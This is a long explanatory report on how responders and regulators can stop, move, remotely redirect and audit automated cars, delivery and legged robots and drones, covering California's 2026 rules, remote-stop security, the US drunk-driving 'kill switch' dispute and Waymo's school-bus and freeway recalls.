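Since 2018 California has required companies to give police a plan for dealing with their automated cars, and its 2026 rules require much more detail. A Texas study, *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025), catalogues companies' plans and the situations that responders face, from routine police stops to crashes. The 20-month project, led by the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, also produced one guide to recognising automated vehicles and another to responding to them.

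Such guides go out of date quickly. Trefz and colleagues warned that their information was accurate only as of April 2025, because companies had started and stopped operating in Texas during the project. Cruise demonstrated a car at the project's summit in April 2024 but gave up its robotaxi service before the report came out. A crew with a printed copy could easily have the wrong telephone number for the car in front of them.

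The steps below follow the topics that California requires a plan to cover, with the reasons for doing them in roughly this order.

The responder needs to know which company runs the car, because the telephone number and the manual controls differ between companies. Plans must describe the vehicles and include pictures or another way to recognise them.

A responder needs to find out whether the car is driving itself. A robotaxi waiting at the kerb has made something like a category 2 stop, in which it still has power and may set off again. Plans must explain how to approach the car safely and how to tell whether the automated mode is on. Until the responder knows, it is safer to stand at the side of the car than in front of it or behind it.

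To let people on the scene reach the operator, plans must give an emergency telephone number and explain how to use the car's two-way voice link. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer within 30 seconds on either. That limit is much shorter than the waits during the San Francisco blackout, but companies would find it hardest to meet in a mass failure.

The operator's remote staff must be able to immobilise the car and to help responders use its override system. But the rules require override instructions only "when equipped", so a car may not have an override. Without one, responders depend on the remote staff or on whatever the ordinary driving controls allow. Wheel chocks or a parked fire engine can keep a stationary car from rolling, but they won't hold back a car whose motor is still driving the wheels.

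**Before freeing the passengers**, it makes sense to immobilise the car so that it can't pull away with someone halfway out of the door. Traffic can be the greater danger, as it was in Wuhan, so officers may need to close a lane before anyone gets out. If the car is on fire, getting people out comes before any telephone call.

Plans must explain how to move the car, with or without help from remote staff. Driving it is usually quickest if it has charge and working controls. Otherwise it needs a tow truck. An electric car often has to travel on a flatbed or with its driven wheels raised, because turning those wheels turns the motor, which can generate current and damage the car.

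Plans must show where the electrical power source is and how to disconnect it. Crews need this mainly for crashes and fires, and can usually leave the battery alone when moving a stalled car. In most electric cars, cutting the low-voltage supply opens the switches that connect the main battery to the rest of the car, but the battery stays charged and can still burn. The cut may also disable the voice link, the electric door handles and the parking brake release, so a crew that disconnects the power too early may have to drag a car it could have driven.

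All this is easier with an undamaged car that has a conventional driver's seat, as in Austin. If a robotaxi had no steering wheel, people on the scene could move it only with help from the remote staff or a tow truck.

### Delivery robots, legged robots and drones

The main risk with a delivery robot on the pavement is assuming that it has stopped for good. Burro's *Safety Systems* describes a wheeled outdoor robot with red stop buttons and a bumper bar, either of which stops the machine at once and applies mechanical brakes. This only pauses the task, and the robot tries to resume once someone clears the stop. That is convenient on a farm or in a warehouse, but on a pavement the robot could drive off when someone releases the button to drag it aside. It is safer to keep the stop engaged, contact the operator or switch off the power, and only then move the robot somewhere that leaves room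 for a wheelchair.

Legged robots are harder to handle. *Operational Health & Safety*, guidance from the University of Melbourne's NExT Lab, tells users of its robot dog never to try to physically restrain it. It lists spasming limbs and an inability to walk as obvious signs of a malfunction, and unsteady movement as a subtler one. The robot's hip and leg joints can also trap fingers and clothing.

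Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* covers a four-legged robot with its stop button on the rear. Users should expect the robot to travel up to about a metre after a safety stop on flat ground, and further on a slope. Rainbow Robotics' *Mechanical safety* warns against sudden manual intervention or forcing the robot to stop on stairs, because it constantly adjusts its posture to stay upright. A responder who meets one on a staircase should clear people from the stairs below and let the robot reach a landing if it can.

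With a humanoid, the first job is to make space. The responder should keep the crowd back by the robot's height, in case it falls, plus the distance it may travel while stopping. This is nearly three metres for a robot that is 1.8 metres tall and needs a metre to stop. Next, the responder should look for whoever is in charge of the robot, who may have a handheld control, as Agility's customers do for Digit. If there is nobody, the responder can press the stop button once people are out of the way, as long as they can reach it without coming within range of a flailing arm. Moving a 70-kilogram robot afterwards takes at least two people, since it weighs about as much as an adult.

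Agility's experience suggests that a stop button is not enough. Even after adding the controlled stop and the handheld control, the company could not guarantee the safety of people nearby, and it kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers. Its newer model, Digit 5, is supposed to work without them. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes how it uses sensors and AI to detect people, then avoids them, stops or sits down. This should prevent some accidents, but it won't help if the fault is in the sensors or in the software that interprets their data. Police called to a shop won't have a factory barrier, but they may be able to contain a robot for a while by closing a door it can't open.

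Drones leave the person on the ground with the fewest options, because stopping one in the air means bringing it down. A 2-kilogram drone 30 metres up has about 590 joules to lose in a fall, roughly the same as the collapsing humanoid, although air resistance will take some of it. Where the law allows, specialists can try several methods:

- **Nets** can catch a drone, but unless something holds the net up, both fall together. A miss can also hit someone.
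- **Radio interference** may make a drone land, hover or fly back to its starting point, depending on how its maker programmed it. It can disrupt other people's communications, and it may have no effect on a drone that is navigating by itself.
- **A forced landing** through the drone's own controls is gentler, but whoever orders it may not be able to see what is underneath.

Often the best response to a malfunctioning small drone is to clear the ground below it, look for the operator and wait, because most small drones run out of battery in well under an hour. Once the drone is down, people should still stay back, because the propellers may restart and a damaged lithium battery can catch fire.

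### Standards for robots that can fall

Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM called stability the number one safety concern for humanoids and said that no current standard fully addressed the risks of robots that must actively balance to stay upright (Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*). An IEEE study group on humanoids also called for measurable stability tests and standards for how a robot behaves when it falls, according to The Robot Report.

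The gap exists because the earlier standards were written for other kinds of machine, before humanoids arrived. The British standards body BSI explains that the main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, doesn't deal with the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and the one for service robots, ISO 13482, excludes industrial workplaces. None of the three fully covers a humanoid carrying boxes around a factory.

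The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill that gap. It covers robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Work began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, whose staff take part in the working group. By June 2026 the standard was at the committee draft stage, with several rounds of review left.

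Even when finished, the new standard will apply only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls. A police officer facing a humanoid in a shopping centre would benefit only if the maker used the same stop in its models used in public. The revised ISO 13482 is more relevant there, since it covers service robots in personal and commercial use and sets requirements for physical contact with people. Its final draft was awaiting approval in June 2026.

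*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most were about physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity.

China may move faster, as its industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids on 2 December 2026, including ones for mechanical safety, electrical safety and data recording. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible. The identifier could also help with the first step at a scene, if an officer could read it without taking the robot apart. The proposal's one-touch switch, which has attracted more attention, turns off the robot's emotional mode but does not stop it from moving.

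### Designing machines that strangers can stop

A stop control helps only if a stranger can find it and reach it safely. Rainbow Robotics puts the button on the back of its robot, so a person has to get behind a machine that may be turning. A button on the front is easier to see, but pressing it puts the person within reach of the arms. Controls on more than one side would help, as would a standard colour and shape across makers.

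Lights can also show what a machine is likely to do, and Burro's robot uses both flashing lights and beeps for this. For a responder, the most useful light would show whether the machine has only paused or its motors have no power, because it is safe to handle only when the motors have no power. Ideally the light would take its signal directly from the power circuit, because a light that depends on the robot's main software could show "safe" when the software is wrong.

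The Californian start-up Satyress has gone further than other makers by publishing its robot's physical weak points. Its Threehalves is a horned, four-legged machine with a humanlike upper body, just under seven feet tall and weighing about 240 pounds (109 kilograms). The company intends it for dangerous work such as forestry, controlled by a person within sight of it. The Debrief's *It’s Obviously Quite Over the Top* describes a stop button on the stomach and compressed-air reservoirs in the chest and on the back. If the air pressure drops, pins lock every joint. Satyress's graphics show a knife and a gun as ways to puncture the reservoirs.

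Lorry parking brakes work in a similar way, with air pressure holding them off and a leak applying them. For Satyress, the attraction is that the lock works even when the software has failed. A company representative told The Debrief that no software or control system can be guaranteed never to have a problem, and that puncturing a reservoir locks the robot without necessarily wrecking it.

A four-legged robot with locked joints has a good chance of staying upright, but a humanoid that locked in mid-stride could tip over. Locking the joints also wouldn't necessarily stop a tool in the robot's grip. Satyress has shown Threehalves holding a petrol chainsaw, which has its own engine. A bullet that misses the reservoir can injure someone beyond it. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), a Newsweek story republished by ChinaTechNews, adds that the maker's instructions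 don't make it legal to shoot the robot.

Nobody has tested any of this on a working machine. Satyress told The Debrief that Threehalves was not yet functional and that a commercial version was more than two years away. The robot is also not autonomous, so it is useful here as a design example rather than as evidence about AI failures.

The size of Satyress's centaur-like robot provides a cruder form of containment. Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers “superpowers” for dangerous jobs* says that the horns are too wide for a standard pedestrian door and that the robot can't turn around in an ordinary hallway. The Debrief, however, says that the standard horns only slow the robot down in doorways and that it would take a larger set to block it completely. In either case, someone running from it could gain time by going indoors. This wouldn't work with a household robot,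 which has to fit through doors to be useful.

Thieves and vandals can use all these features too. A thief can press the same button as a firefighter to stop a delivery robot, then take the food. Attackers can use published weak points to decide where to aim. Activists in San Francisco showed how easily people can disable robotaxis with traffic cones, and deliberately stopped cars could hold up an ambulance just as cars stopped by a software fault can.

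People used those cones to stop cars that had no public stop button, so leaving the button out mostly harms people who need it in an emergency. Makers can limit the damage from misuse by separating the power to stop a machine from the power to move it. Anyone could press the stop, which would lock the brakes and alert the operator, but driving the machine away would require the operator's permission or proof that the person is a responder. The button would be of little use to a thief, because the robot would be heavy, its wheels would be locked and its camera would record the theft.

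The case for a stop control that anyone can reach is stronger for some machines than for others. On a pavement robot or a humanoid, a false stop usually causes a delay of a few minutes, while a missing button could lead to an injury, so the control should be on the outside. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane can endanger its passengers and block a whole street, so it is reasonable to put the control inside the car or behind a panel that responders know how to open.

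## Should officials be able to stop or redirect machines remotely?

A remote command is often the only quick way to stop or redirect a car at motorway speed or a drone in flight. Officials could have one of three kinds of control over such machines. They could ask the operator to act, but the operator may refuse or respond slowly. They could send a binding message, which the operator must act on through its own systems. Or they could have an off switch that stops the machine without involving the operator.

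During the 2025 blackout, San Francisco could only make requests, and a Waymo car blocked Grant Avenue despite two requests. California now uses binding messages instead. Texas responded to similar incidents with licensing, emergency response plans and stronger fleet oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

### How California's system works

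California passed a law known as AB 1777 in 2024, and its emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. They let officials send an emergency geofencing directive, an electronic message telling a company to keep its driverless vehicles out of a defined area. The text of the statute on FindLaw sets out the process:

1. An agency notifies the company that it wants to start sending messages. The company has 30 business days to supply the information the agency needs.
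2. In an emergency, an official sends a message that identifies the area by street address, intersection, coordinates or another reasonable method. Police officers, other first responders and dispatchers can all do this.
3. The message states how long the vehicles must stay away.
4. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
5. The official can extend the time if necessary.

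An emergency has to be sudden and unexpected, so a parade or a planned protest wouldn't qualify by itself. The official doesn't need special equipment, because the law allows any commonly available means of communication.

An official dealing with a single car would normally use the emergency telephone line or the car's voice link, which the company must answer within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know what the company's vehicles are doing and be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it or make it move as the official directs. Heavy goods vehicles don't need the voice link, but the telephone and geofencing rules apply to them.

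A quick answer doesn't guarantee that the car will move, as the Dallas deputy found. Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff and found that the staff generally advise the car rather than drive it. If the software can't find a way to leave, the person on the phone may only be able to keep the car still and let the officer take over. Markey (2026) also found that the companies differ in where they base these staff, what qualifications they require and how much connection delay they accept.

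### What the two-minute rule requires

The two-minute deadline applies to the company's instruction, and the cars may take longer to leave. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) originally proposed banning driverless vehicles from operating in the area until the agency let them back in. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the department agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The final wording, in the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires only that the company "issue direction to its fleet".

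Under the California DMV's regulation, a company could send the instruction after 90 seconds and meet the deadline even if a car failed to follow it. The department's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), makes the rule sound stricter than it is by stating that no driverless vehicle may enter the area and any vehicle already inside must leave.

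The penalties are also uncertain. The statute sets no fine for missing the deadline. The department may restrict or suspend a company's permit, depending on the circumstances, according to the press release. Police can write a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the California Assembly Transportation Committee points out that these notices carry no specified penalty. Under the testing rules, the department must give 15 days' notice before suspending a permit unless it finds an "imminent hazard". That standard requires a substantial likelihood of severe injury, so one late response to a message would rarely meet it.

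Two minutes is a long time in traffic. At 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, a car covers:

13.4 m/s × 120 s ≈ 1,600 metres

A car could therefore be a mile away when the official sends the message and reach the scene before the company has to do anything. At that speed, it would cross the 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) that Austin officials had expected Waymo to keep clear in 23 seconds. City traffic is usually slower, but that also means cars already inside the area take longer to leave. At 5 metres per second, a car at its centre needs another minute to drive 300 metres, and longer if fire engines have blocked the road.

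The directive is useful in an emergency that lasts an hour, because it keeps later cars from adding to the problem. It can't prevent a collision that is about to happen, because only the car's own brakes, or someone already in control of it, can act quickly enough.

There seems to be no public record of an official using a directive since July. The website Live in the Future argues that the Waymo cars that stalled in San Francisco on 4 July proved that the rule can't work. But it doesn't show that anyone sent a directive that night, and it gives contradictory dates for the event. An agency that notified a company on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August for the information it needed. The flat batteries are better evidence of a limit, since a car with no charge can't drive away when ordered to.

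The statute doesn't require anyone to publish a log of directives, so evidence may be slow to appear. A city could collect it by recording when it sent each message and when the last car left the area.

### Keeping false orders out

A channel that can divert or stop a whole fleet is an obvious target for attackers. Someone who forged a command could send hundreds of cars onto the one road that an ambulance needs, or stop them all in traffic.

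Neither the statute nor the regulation specifies how a company should check who sent a directive. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands". This requirement deals with attackers who break into the car or its link to the company. But an attacker could also send the company a convincing email that appears to come from a fire department. If the staff believed it, they would send the cars a genuine command, which the cars' defences would not detect as false.

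The 30-business-day set-up period gives both sides time to prevent this. Each agency could receive a digital key for signing its messages, and the company's computers could check a signature in a fraction of a second. Each message would also need a time and a serial number, so that an attacker couldn't record it and send it again later.

The delays are more likely to come from people. An officer may have lost a password, or a crew from the next county may never have enrolled. A company could handle this by acting immediately on any plausible request to avoid a few streets for ten minutes, then ringing the dispatch centre to confirm it. A false request would only make some passengers' rides longer. An order to stop hundreds of cars where they are is much more dangerous, so requiring a second official to approve it would be reasonable.

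Manufacturers often already have remote access, whether or not officials do. According to Fortune (2025), Ruter, which says it runs half of Norway's public transport, tested two electric buses in 2025 inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. One was new and made by the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was three years old and made by the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Both are ordinary buses with drivers, so the test concerned remote access rather than AI.

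Unlike the VDL bus, the Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates, and Yutong had access to the control system for its battery and power supply through a mobile connection. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concludes that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not connected to the internet.

Yutong replied that remote control was technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not the vehicle's controls. Ruter's conflicting account of what the connection can reach is more convincing because Ruter examined a bus, though it hasn't reported that anyone stopped one this way. Yutong could also be right that nobody can steer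 the bus remotely, since steering is much harder than cutting the power.

Ruter responded by building firewalls and delaying incoming signals so that its staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus. This was fairly easy because the bus has only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world. But these defences could also delay a legitimate emergency stop. A separate channel that can carry a stop command but can't change software could avoid this. Ruter expects newer buses to be harder to isolate as makers add driver assistance and automation.

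On 20 September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in Unitree's robots that gave an attacker complete control of several models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids and two robot dogs. A compromised robot could automatically take over others within wireless range. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* calls this the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

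Another team found a weakness in Unitree's cloud service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet, according to *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao at a 2025 hacker congress. The danger of a central control channel is that one flaw exposes every machine connected to it. In August 2026 a researcher disclosed two more flaws in a version of the G1. The Hacker News could not confirm that Unitree had released a fix for either (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

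An attacker with complete control of a robot might be able to block a stop command, or report that the robot has stopped when it hasn't. A remote stop is more trustworthy if it goes to a separate safety controller that the robot's main computer can't overrule, like the one in Digit. If a flaw can spread from the affected robot to others, responders should also move other machines of the same make out of its wireless range.

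### When a stop command makes things worse

Stopping one misbehaving car is often sensible, but stopping a whole fleet can block a city. Suppose an official ordered 400 robotaxis to stop wherever they were, and each then needed someone to collect it. If the company had 20 crews and each car took half an hour, clearing them would take:

400 ÷ 20 × 0.5 hours = 10 hours

These numbers are only illustrative, but far fewer stranded cars caused serious trouble in the San Francisco blackout. The same problem arises when a moving car detects that its driver is drunk. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, warns that stopping such a car in its lane "may lead to significant unintended consequences".

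California's directive avoids this problem because it tells cars to leave or stay away. An official who wants a particular car to stop can ask by telephone. For a fleet-wide fault, the best order would usually be to take no new passengers and park off the road. An order to stop immediately makes sense for a fleet only if the cars are more dangerous moving than standing still, for example if their brakes might fail or an attacker is steering them.

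Other machines need different commands, such as "land" for a drone or "sit down" for a humanoid. Directives would suit drones and delivery robots, since both navigate by location. They would be less useful for a humanoid indoors, because an address or set of coordinates doesn't identify a room. California's law covers only vehicles, so it wouldn't apply to humanoids.

Remote commands also depend on a working network, which a long power cut can take down. California requires companies to use a redundant communications network and to explain what a car will do if it loses its connection, but largely lets them choose what the car does.

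If every car stops when it loses its connection, a network failure stops the whole fleet, but if the cars carry on, nobody can recall them. A reasonable compromise is for each car to continue for a short time, find somewhere out of traffic and park. Cars can also store directives they have already received. Each directive includes a duration, so a car that later goes offline can still keep out of the restricted area until the restriction ends.

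### The American "kill switch" dispute

Many Americans first heard of remote stopping through a dispute about drunk driving. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law in November 2021, directs NHTSA to require new passenger cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The technology can monitor how the person drives, measure blood alcohol, or do both, and it must work without any action by the driver.

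Opponents call this a kill switch. The Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) claims that it "empowers government to remotely disable the vehicles". The statutory definition that NHTSA reproduces describes a car that makes the decision itself, without a command from an official, and includes no power for the government to disable cars remotely.

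Other objections are stronger. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, asked how a driver would "appeal your roadside conviction" after a car shut down. Tennant (2026), who quotes him, asks whether government agents could access the data or activate the system without a warrant, and whether hackers could shut off a car. These worries are reasonable even though the law creates no remote switch, because a car that can refuse to drive already contains much of the equipment such a switch would need. A later law or a security flaw could open that equipment to remote control. NHTSA lists cybersecurity and privacy among the problems it has to solve before proposing a rule.

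Accuracy is the biggest obstacle for now. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warns that even a 99.9% accurate system for detecting drunk drivers could make "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes, either stopping sober people from driving or letting drunk people drive. The agency doesn't show its calculation, and the figure looks low, because a system that checked every trip and got one in a thousand wrong would make about 227 million mistakes a year. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy.

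However, crashes involving a driver over the usual legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30% of all US traffic deaths. A working system could save thousands of lives a year, so the case for continuing the research is strong.

The law set a deadline of November 2024 for a rule and allowed an extension of up to three years. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against Massie's attempt to cut off funding for the requirement, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). In June a House committee approved a spending bill that would block money for developing the rule, Bloomberg Government reported in *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026). Fix (2026) wrote in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a column critical of the technology, that NHTSA had still not issued regulations by late October. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car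 Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* and Hughes's *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (2026) reject the rumour that the switches will arrive in 2027.

### Who should hold the control?

The case for a direct government off switch is that operators sometimes fail, as Waymo's hotline did during the blackout. A company might also go out of business, lose control of its systems to an attacker or hesitate to stop a profitable fleet. In Wuhan, where the fault seems to have been in the robotaxi system itself, asking the company to send a command might have achieved nothing.

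A government switch wouldn't necessarily solve these problems. If it worked through the company's servers, it would fail when they did. If it bypassed them, every manufacturer would have to build a second route into its machines, which attackers could also try to use. Thousands of dispatchers and officers might need access, and an attacker would have to steal only one person's credentials. Officials would also often know less than the operator. A remote assistant can see through the car's cameras that it is on a railway crossing, while a dispatcher may see only a dot on a map.

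For fleets, it is therefore better to leave control with the operator and require it to obey officials' messages, provided this works in an emergency. Regulators could test it by sending practice directives without warning and ringing the emergency line during a simulated mass failure. A company that couldn't answer within 30 seconds would have to hire more staff or run fewer cars. If the operator doesn't respond at all, officials still need a way to stop and move the machine by hand.

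A direct switch is easier to justify for one machine that an officer can see. A short-range control could stop a delivery robot or make a humanoid sit down, even when the mobile network is down. The officer could check that nobody was underneath, and a mistake would affect only that machine. But the Unitree flaws show that attackers can exploit short-range wireless too, so the control should only be able to stop the machine.

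## What do software audits and updates achieve, and where do they fall short?

Stopping a machine, by hand or by remote command, leaves the fault in it and in every other machine running the same software. Software audits and over-the-air updates can find the cause and correct it across a whole fleet within weeks. But Waymo's robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses after one software recall, and were driving into closed freeway lanes again about three months after the company installed the fix for another.

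### What an auditor can examine

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about its cars' behaviour around school buses, shows what American officials can ask for. For each incident, the agency wanted video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it, and a synchronised picture of the car's planned path and the movements it had predicted for other road users. Waymo also had to supply recordings of any remote assistance, the software version in use, every related test or simulation, and every relevant design change since March 2020 or due in the next 120 days.

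A company that doesn't answer fully faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a ceiling of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, a single violation would take nearly 14 years to reach the ceiling. For a company owned by Alphabet, the threat of a court order probably matters more than these fines.

Reading the code works best for rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as the conditions under which a car shuts down its automated driving. Much of a modern driving system consists of neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of learned values. An auditor could inspect every value and still not know whether the car will stop for a bus.

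Logs are more useful after an incident, when an auditor can use them to reconstruct what the car detected, what it predicted other road users would do and which path it chose. A car that drives through a row of cones may have failed to recognise them, or may have recognised them but treated something else as more dangerous. The two faults need different corrections, and a police officer at the kerb can't tell which one occurred.

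In simulation, engineers can replay the scene with corrected software, then change the light, the traffic or the position of the cones and run it thousands more times. This is cheap, and nobody gets hurt when the software fails.

Auditors can also examine the company's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They look for assumptions that may not hold, such as that remote staff can always answer quickly, which proved false during the San Francisco blackout.

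Software audits and updates work well for faults like the one that made a driverless test car crash in Fremont, California, in October 2021. The car, operated by the robotaxi developer Pony.ai, hit a central divider and a traffic sign, but nobody was hurt. A rounding discrepancy had caused a diagnostic check to falsely detect an error in the car's position and shut down the automated driving system less than three seconds before the crash. Pony.ai corrected the software and recalled three cars in March 2022, in what NHTSA called the first recall of an automated driving system.

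Nobody could have found the rounding discrepancy by inspecting the damaged car. But this was an easy case, with three test cars and one narrow error that engineers could reproduce, while Waymo's faults involved thousands of cars and several causes.

### A fault that arrived in an update

Waymo designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature had caused no known trouble around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing.

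A bystander would have thought the car had ignored the bus. Only someone with the logs and the release history could have found that a courtesy feature and a new prediction method were interacting badly.

Waymo detected the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a company committee decided to release a fix before the next scheduled update. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

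Installing the update took only part of the eight weeks between the first known case and the last updated car, and the cars kept running in the meantime. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from those weeks, but no collisions resulted.

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after it had finished installing the fix. In the United States, a company can therefore update every car before the regulator has seen a description of the change. Before the recall, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had to email Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix.

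### What happened in Austin afterwards

The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop running its cars while children were getting on and off buses. The company declined because it considered its software fixes sufficient, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

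Software updates did not stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses in Texas. The school district reported five violations in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November cases may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but by 1 December every affected car had been updated for at least two weeks.

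The remote agent's mistake on 12 January 2026 helps to explain why violations continued. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

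Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the robotaxi did no worse than much of the traffic around it. The November correction dealt with a different problem. To prevent this mistake, the agent would have needed a better view or better training, or the car would have had to stay put when its own cameras showed flashing lights. An auditor who examined only the software on the car could easily have missed the mistake. In its letter, NHTSA had sensibly defined the system under investigation to include related equipment and data outside the vehicle.

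Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 14 January, this time one on a special-needs route. The NTSB also opened an investigation into an incident on 25 March, when children were boarding, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software fix. The agency keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

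Both statements could be true if later changes fixed what the first change missed. The query may even show that the November correction fixed the fault it targeted and that the later incidents had other causes, but children getting off buses would still have been at risk after the correction.

These investigations are slow. NHTSA opened its query almost a year after Waymo finished installing the correction. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer, concluded early in 2026 that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. He expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). By then Waymo will probably have replaced the software under investigation many times.

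### Waymo on the freeway

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone. Waymo cars did the same thing five more times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

The problem returned in another form a month later, on 18 May, when seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. The company wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

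Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars and began installing new software on 16 June. The update recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to keep cars away from planned construction and to let remote staff help more if a car entered a construction zone. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

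It took one day to restrict the cars and another six weeks to correct them. While the restriction lasted, road workers didn't have to rely on Waymo's engineers having found the right cause.

Despite the correction, Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to the recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

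The next day a Waymo car on Interstate 280 came up behind a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while someone clears debris or a crash. The car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder. According to Potter's description of the video in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, an officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

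On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applied to both the company's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the cars' repeated incursions posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the order, and it has given no date for doing so.

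After the order became public on 17 November, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides across the country, although California has no authority outside its borders. Waymo had been offering these rides in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company continued freeway testing with trained staff behind the wheel.

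On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each appearing to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 driverless cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of November the company was still working on a permanent remedy for that problem, and the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

The other recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November, the day of the encounter on Interstate 280.

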